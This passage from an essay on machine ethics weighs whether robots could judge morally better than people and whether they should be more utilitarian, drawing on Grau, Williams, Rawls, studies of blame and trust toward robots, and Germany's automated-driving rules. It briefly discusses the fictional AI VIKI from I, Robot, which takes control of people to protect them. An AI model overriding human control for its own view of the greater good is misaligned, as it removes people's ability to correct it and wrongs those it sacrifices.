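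We can judge one decision worse than another without settling whether moral facts exist. For example, we can say that a surgeon decides worse when she is drunk because she would agree when sober. Arvan similarly thinks that AI could make better moral choices by our own standards. A self-driving car can consider more factors than a driver who brakes by reflex, but it may still do worse if it weighs them badly. Only trials can establish how well it weighs them.

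The replies in Poulsen and colleagues differ on whether machines could be morally better than people. Alejandro Rosas thinks people usually fail morally from temptation rather than ignorance of moral norms. A machine without selfish drives could have what Kant called a "holy will", which follows the moral law spontaneously. He sees no need to wait for absolute moral truths, because we already agree on enough, such as human rights, to get started. Erica Neely expects machines to be better than us mainly at keeping all the relevant factors in mind. Winfield calls it "a fallacy" that a robot can resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans, and cites the trouble his own rescue robot had in choosing between two people.

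Winfield's conclusion is too strong for that evidence. A simple instruction to stick to one choice might have stopped the rescuer from dithering, and an early robot's failure doesn't show what later ones will be unable to do. Rosas may be too hopeful, because a robot without selfish drives can still serve the interests of whoever built it. A manufacturer, rather than a driver, may be tempted to favour passengers over pedestrians, since passengers buy its cars.

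Consistency has drawbacks too. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that it is good only if we know that the machine is consistently right. If 1,000 human rescuers each misjudge 5% of concrete slabs, they will probably make different mistakes, but 1,000 robots running the same program with the same error rate will all fail on the same kind of slab. The average number of mistakes is the same, but after an earthquake in a city that used that kind of slab everywhere, every robot could fail at once. However, engineers who found the fault could correct all the robots in a day, which nobody can do with 1,000 people.

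Formosa and Ryan reply that a machine may not need the emotions that people need for good judgement. They also mention work by the roboticist Ronald Arkin on giving military robots a functional equivalent of guilt, which would affect their decisions without making them feel anything. Copying the effects of guilt may be feasible, because a program can tighten its own restrictions after an action turns out badly. Sympathy is probably harder to replace, because it affects what people notice.

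Removing only some human faults could also make decisions worse. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, distinguishes inhuman, "better-human" and human-like moral machines, and argues that each type creates its own problem of control. With better-human machines, correcting one source of error may magnify another. Suppose rescuers attempt too many dangerous operations because they are overconfident and too few because they are squeamish, and that the two faults roughly cancel out. A robot designed without the squeamishness but with the overconfidence would attempt too many.

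The remaining worry is that we would lose our own moral skills. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite Aristotle's view that practising moral judgement is part of a good life. Adam Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates's claim that writing would make people forgetful, which he says nobody has shown to be true. Neely points out that owning a calculator does not stop her from doing some sums herself. Formosa and Ryan add that it would be perverse to refuse better decisions just so that we can keep making worse ones. Their argument is persuasive where lives are at stake, and people will have many other occasions to practise moral judgement.

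But a loss of moral skill would also make people worse at checking the robots. The Andersons hope that ethical robots will serve as role models and improve human conduct. If that happens, people will increasingly learn their moral views from machines. A later survey might find that nearly everyone approves of what the robots do, but this would be weak evidence that the robots were right.

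## Should a robot be more utilitarian than a person?

Some objections to utilitarianism concern what it requires of the person who follows it, and others concern the harm it permits that person to do to others. Grau argues that only the second kind applies to robots. If he is right, a robot should be more impartial than we expect people to be, but no readier to harm one person for the sake of others.

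### The detective and the girl

Grau starts from the rescue in the film *I, Robot*, where a robot saves the detective Del Spooner, who has a 45% chance of survival, and leaves a 12-year-old girl, whose chance is 11%, to drown. With these odds, a utilitarian robot should choose the girl only if saving her life is worth more than about 4.1 times as much as saving his.

Her youth does not get her close to that. Suppose that Spooner is 35 and that both of them would otherwise live to 82. Going to the girl then saves an expected 0.11 × 70 = 7.7 years of life, and going to Spooner saves 0.45 × 47 = 21. On years alone, the robot should choose her only if he were 65 or older. Her family's grief could still justify choosing her if nobody would miss Spooner, but it would have to count for as much as another 122 years of life.

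Spooner thinks the robot did wrong anyway. "11% is more than enough," he says, adding that a human being would have known that. A rescuer who made the choice he wanted in 100 such accidents would save about 11 people instead of 45.

Spooner may mean that the robot undervalued the girl, but Grau doubts it. Later in the film, Spooner orders another robot to save a woman he cares about instead of helping him stop VIKI, a computer that is taking control of people to protect them. Grau concludes that Spooner objects to the calculating itself. On this view, a decent rescuer would have gone to the girl without calculating.

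### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams had made a similar complaint about utilitarianism. He imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. A utilitarian can often justify saving the wife, for instance because people live better when couples can rely on each other. But Williams suggested that the wife might hope her husband's only thought was "she is my wife". If he also has to think that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations, he has "one thought too many".

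Grau argues that utilitarians cannot fully answer Williams by saying that their theory is a criterion of rightness, so the man need not think about it while his wife is drowning. The theory may permit him to act without calculating, but that permission still rests on an impartial sum, which is what troubled Williams.

Grau calls this the integrity objection, because utilitarianism requires people to set aside the attachments and projects that hold their lives together. In another of Williams's cases, a chemist who hates chemical weapons needs work, and a laboratory offers him a job developing them. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and make faster progress. A utilitarian would say he should accept, and would count his lifelong opposition only as one more source of unhappiness. Susan Wolf similarly argued that a perfect "moral saint" would hardly have a life of her own.

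Peter Railton replied on behalf of consequentialists that a man can love his wife without reservation and still be prepared to change how he lives if living differently would do more good. This makes the theory easier to live by, though Williams could still object to making the man's way of life conditional on how much good it does.

Grau thinks the objection probably doesn't apply to robots. A robot has no wife or lifelong cause unless somebody designs it to have them, so its designer can prevent the conflict by leaving them out. He adds that it may be wrong to put them in. If engineers gave a robot a self that needed a meaningful life, and then made it subordinate that life to the general good, they would create the problem Williams described. Grau allows that robots might develop in ways nobody planned, in which case the designer's choice would not determine whether the conflict arises.

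He seems right about a public rescue robot, but privately owned robots are harder. Suppose a mother sends her household robot into a burning house to fetch her son, and it comes out with two of the neighbours' children instead. The robot has no attachments, but she does, and she bought it partly to help the people she loves. If she may save her own child first, she does not obviously lose this permission when she acts through a machine. A utilitarian would say the robot did better than she would have. Anyone who accepts Williams's objection has some reason to think it should have done as she asked.

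Even if one objection to utilitarianism does not apply to robots, that does not show that utilitarianism is true. A robot would lack one excuse for favoring some people over others, but it might still have to respect other limits.

### The separateness of persons

A person who goes to the dentist accepts pain now for healthy teeth later. This makes sense because the same person gets both the pain and the healthy teeth. In 1971 John Rawls objected that utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one person to a whole society. By that reasoning, a policy that hurts Ann is right if it helps Ben more, even though Ann gets nothing in return for her pain. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

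Grau applies this to the organ case, in which a doctor kills a healthy but lonely man to save five patients. The man loses his life, and the happiness of five strangers does not compensate him. It makes no difference to him whether the surgeon is a person or a robot. A designer cannot remove this objection by changing the robot, because the objection concerns the victim. Grau therefore rejects robots that treat people in a utilitarian way, even though he thinks such robots could be built without internal conflict.

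This also explains what is wrong with VIKI. It could be a good utilitarian and still wrong the people it sacrifices. Grau points out that the film gives no reason to think VIKI's forecasts are mistaken, and humanity may really be on course to destroy itself.

The objection applies less to Spooner's rescue, where the robot harms nobody and cannot save both people. Someone who refuses to add up different people's gains can still compare one person's gain with another's. Rescue would give Spooner a 45% chance of survival and the girl an 11% chance, so he has the stronger claim and the robot should still choose him.

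In the collapsed building, the two methods lead to different choices. The lone victim would gain a 0.9 chance of survival, and each of the three only 0.4. She has a stronger claim than any one of them, so a robot that compared people one at a time would go to her, although it would save fewer lives on average. Many people who agree with Rawls about the organs would hesitate here. They can favor the larger group when claims are equally strong, but they still need to say how many weaker claims outweigh a strong one.

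Grau does accept that robots could be utilitarian in how they treat each other. The robots in the film work as a group and have no strong sense of themselves as individuals, so sacrificing one for the others seems unobjectionable. He compares them to animals, which Robert Nozick suggested we might treat along utilitarian lines while giving people stronger protection. Nozick doubted, though, that this view was the whole truth about animals. If today's robots feel nothing, the question of whether sacrificing one would wrong it hardly arises.

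### How utilitarians reply

A utilitarian can agree that robots should never take organs from healthy patients, because rules that protect rights may produce more well-being than case-by-case calculation. Two-level utilitarians have long said the same about people. Suppose a hospital's robots kill one healthy patient a year and use the organs to save five, a gain of four lives. The hospital also treats 10,000 other patients a year who would die without care. If the news gets out and frightens away more than one in 2,500 of them, the policy causes more deaths than it prevents.

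This reply may work better for robots than for people. A lone surgeon might keep a killing secret, but thousands of robots could run the same program, and anyone who inspected the program or read a leaked copy would know how all of them would act.

Critics answer that the reply gives the wrong reason for sparing the patient. If the robots could keep their secret, or if frightened patients came back after a month, the utilitarian calculation might favor killing him. Most of us think he has a right to live that does not depend on how other patients would react. The utilitarian can say only that such cases are rare and we should distrust our intuitions about them.

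Utilitarians also point out that refusing to weigh harms leads to more deaths. Suppose the robot can reach the group of three only by crossing the slab above the lone victim, which would kill her, and it has no way to rescue her. A robot that will never kill leaves the three to die, though each of them is a separate person too. Defenders of rights reply that a right not to be killed limits what others may do to you and does not oblige them to minimise the number of deaths. That position is coherent, but its defenders have to accept that all four people die here, including the one whose right the robot respected.

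Suppose a robot ambulance saves twenty people a year by driving fast, but also kills one pedestrian. Saving the twenty cannot compensate the pedestrian, yet few of us would want the ambulance to obey every speed limit. The usual defence of speeding is that anybody might need an ambulance, so the policy improved the pedestrian's own chances of survival before the accident.

In 1975 the philosopher John Harris described an imaginary lottery that this defence would also support. It kills a random healthy citizen whenever that person's organs could save two or more others. The lottery would improve everyone's chances of a long life, as the ambulance does, but most people find it horrifying. So either improving everyone's chances is not enough to justify a death, or most people are wrong to be horrified.

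### Do people want utilitarian robots?

People often judge a robot's choice differently from the same choice by a person. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues reported two experiments, with 316 participants, in which a person or a robot could sacrifice one life to save several. Participants blamed the person more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally for either. They also rated the sacrifice as more wrong than doing nothing when a person made the choice, but less wrong when a robot did.

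People seem to want robots to be more utilitarian than people are. However, a year later Malle's group found this difference only for a robot that did not look human. The design also doesn't separate refusing to act from refusing to choose by the number of lives saved, because the robot could avoid killing only by doing nothing. Participants may have disliked only the inaction, since people may expect a rescue machine to act in an emergency.

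*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) used a dilemma that removed the option of doing nothing. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, all three fall into the water, and a lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the pair. The researchers ran seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total. About 19,000 people also responded to the story in a survey on the website of Finland's public broadcaster.

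Visitors to the website rated each rescue by a robot from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (very acceptable). They then rated a version in which the motor had failed and nobody was to blame:

| Cause of the accident | Robot rescues the fisherman | Robot rescues the two motorboaters |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk motorboaters | 6.32 | 2.94 |
| Motor failure | 4.93 | 5.10 |

Innocence influenced survey respondents' choices far more than saving an extra life, which had very little effect. The survey may understate the preference for saving more people, since all respondents read about the drunk motorboaters first. In an experiment with 915 people, where both parties were innocent or both were drunk, participants clearly preferred saving two people over one.

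The experiments also compared robots with human lifeguards. In the first, 216 Finns rated a robot about one point lower on a seven-point scale for saving the two drunks than for saving the fisherman. For a human lifeguard the gap was 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. When both parties were equally to blame, the robot scored about half a point lower than the human for saving one instead of two, but robot and human scored the same for saving two. Across the experiments, people judged robots more harshly than humans mainly when the robot broke the norm that the story emphasized most.

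So in these experiments people held robots to stricter standards, but the standards were not especially utilitarian. A utilitarian lifeguard would save the two drunks unless leaving them had a further benefit, such as discouraging others from drinking before they go boating. That benefit would have to be worth more than one life each time a lifeguard applied the policy. Someone who ignores the risk of drowning is unlikely to be put off by a lifeguard's priorities.

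Researchers continue to find such differences. Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff documented them again in 2025, and call them "value forks".

### Trusting a utilitarian adviser

Myers and Everett studied trust in advisers rather than blame. In their first study, 1,008 people in Britain read advice on moral dilemmas from either a human expert or an AI. Some dilemmas involved harming one person as a means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding with it. In others the harm was a side effect, such as redirecting poisonous gas from a room with six patients into a room with one.

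Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice. They trusted utilitarian advisers less in cases like the baby, where somebody is used as a means, and more in cases like the gas, where harm is redirected. Much of this was because participants trusted advisers who agreed with them, since 70% of their own answers favoured redirecting the harm and only 42% favoured using somebody as a means. But when Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, participants still trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of case.

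Their second study, with 1,030 people, separated two parts of utilitarianism that match Grau's two objections. The separateness objection is about "instrumental harm," which means harming someone for the greater good. Williams objected to "impartial beneficence," or giving no priority to the people close to you. In one dilemma about impartial beneficence, an engineer could spend a week building houses for strangers or keep her housebound mother company.

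Participants chose the impartial option only 22% of the time, compared with 45% for the harmful one. Even so, once Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, participants no longer distrusted advisers who recommended impartiality. They still distrusted advisers who recommended harm, and distrusted the human advisers more than the AI. They also found utilitarian advice less surprising from the AI. Perhaps a person who recommends smothering a baby reveals something alarming about herself, while people already expect a machine to think that way.

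How an adviser talks may also matter. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study that compared a warm chatbot with a competent-sounding one. When the stakes were high, participants credited the competent chatbot with more moral agency, particularly when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. This does not contradict Myers and Everett, because people can credit a chatbot with moral agency without trusting it. The study suggests that careful explanation could reduce some of the distrust, whether or not the advice is good.

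### Cars that people praise but would not buy

Participants in the studies of lifeguards and advisers had nothing to lose. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about cars that might sacrifice their passengers. In the first of six online surveys, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

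Participants wanted other people to drive utilitarian cars but preferred to ride in protective ones themselves. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would always protect them was 50, compared with 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to save more pedestrians.

A government could solve this by requiring every car to minimise casualties, but most participants opposed that too. Their median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. They held machines to a slightly higher standard than people. They considered self-sacrifice about equally moral for a human driver and an algorithm, but were more willing to have the law require it of the algorithm.

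Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. In an invented example, human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, self-driving cars would prevent 900 of those deaths, and utilitarian crash settings would prevent five more. If requiring those settings kept people driving more than about 0.6% of traffic themselves, the law would cause more deaths than it prevented. A utilitarian government might then allow cars that protect their passengers first.

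This is a point about what people will buy, and it could change. In 2015 hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car, and people are not always good at predicting what they will buy. Robot taxi passengers also do not choose the car's settings, though they may still refuse to ride.

### What the surveys cannot settle

These findings do not show how a robot ought to behave. People may expect robots to be utilitarian because films portray machines as cold. Spooner also expects this, and hates robots for it. General arguments for or against following human judgement do not help much, because the participants in these studies apply different standards to people and robots, and someone has to decide whether the difference is justified.

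To justify making a robot more utilitarian than a person, we would have to find a relevant difference between them. Having no life to lose is a good candidate. Nobody could have demanded that Wesley Autrey jump in front of a subway train, but we can demand it of a robot that feels nothing. Having no family is another, at least for robots that serve the public. Both are reasons for a robot to give more help than we can require of a person, but neither makes it more acceptable to kill someone as a means of helping others.

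Participants may also forget that people design robots. Suppose a robot kills one worker to save four, and a survey finds that most people do not blame it. An engineer decided months earlier that it should act this way. If it would have been wrong for her to kill the worker herself, she needs a better defence than that a machine did it. She could say that she did not know who would die, and that her rule made everyone safer. Germany's official rules for self-driving cars rely heavily on that defence.

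### The German rules on weighing lives

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry (BMVI) appointed a commission to write ethical rules for automated driving. Its 14 members included lawyers, engineers, philosophers and theologians, and its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The BMVI Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules. According to Traffic Technology Today, the German cabinet then adopted a plan to put the results into effect.

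According to the Australian transport research centre iMOVE, the rules put human life before property and, if an accident is unavoidable, forbid the car to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The rules apply only to cars, but a rescue robot that followed them could not count the girl's longer future in her favour, so it would have saved Spooner without having to work out whether her life was worth 4.1 times as much as his. The rules also conflict with the preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors, who wanted cars to spare the young.

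The law firm Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* reports that the commission prohibited weighing one number of victims against another, but said that manufacturers should program cars to reduce the number of people harmed in general. These demands seem to conflict, because if a car can hit either one person or three, a program that reduces the number harmed will hit the one.

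A member of the commission defended the distinction in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. The interviewer asked how the rule fitted with the Constitutional Court's decision that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to save a larger group of people on the ground. The member replied that the plane contains real, identifiable people, whereas a manufacturer programs cars without knowing who the victims will be.

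This distinction is weaker than it sounds. In 2006 the Court struck down a statute that parliament had passed without knowing who would be on any hijacked plane. The statute might have made every citizen slightly safer, as Harris's lottery would, but the Court still objected that it treated the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. If not knowing who the victims will be makes a rule acceptable, the Court should have upheld the statute. And a robot does only what its program specifies, so when the car must hit either one person or three, the general rule determines which of those four people are hit.

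A better way to reconcile the two demands is to ask whom the car already endangers. The commission also ruled that people involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches three pedestrians in the road. Steering within the lane and hitting one of them instead of all three reduces the harm among people already at risk. Mounting the pavement and hitting someone who was safe there would sacrifice an outsider. A utilitarian would see no difference between the two if one person dies either way, but distinguishing them lets both parts of the rule apply and resembles the limit that Grau wants to place on robots.

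Part of this became law in July 2021, when an amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act set conditions for cars that drive without anyone at the wheel in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must aim to prevent and reduce harm, give human life the highest priority, and not weigh people by personal characteristics when a danger to life is unavoidable. The Act does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims against one another. It therefore leaves unclear whether a car may hit one person on the pavement to spare three others, though it clearly rules out choosing between them by age.
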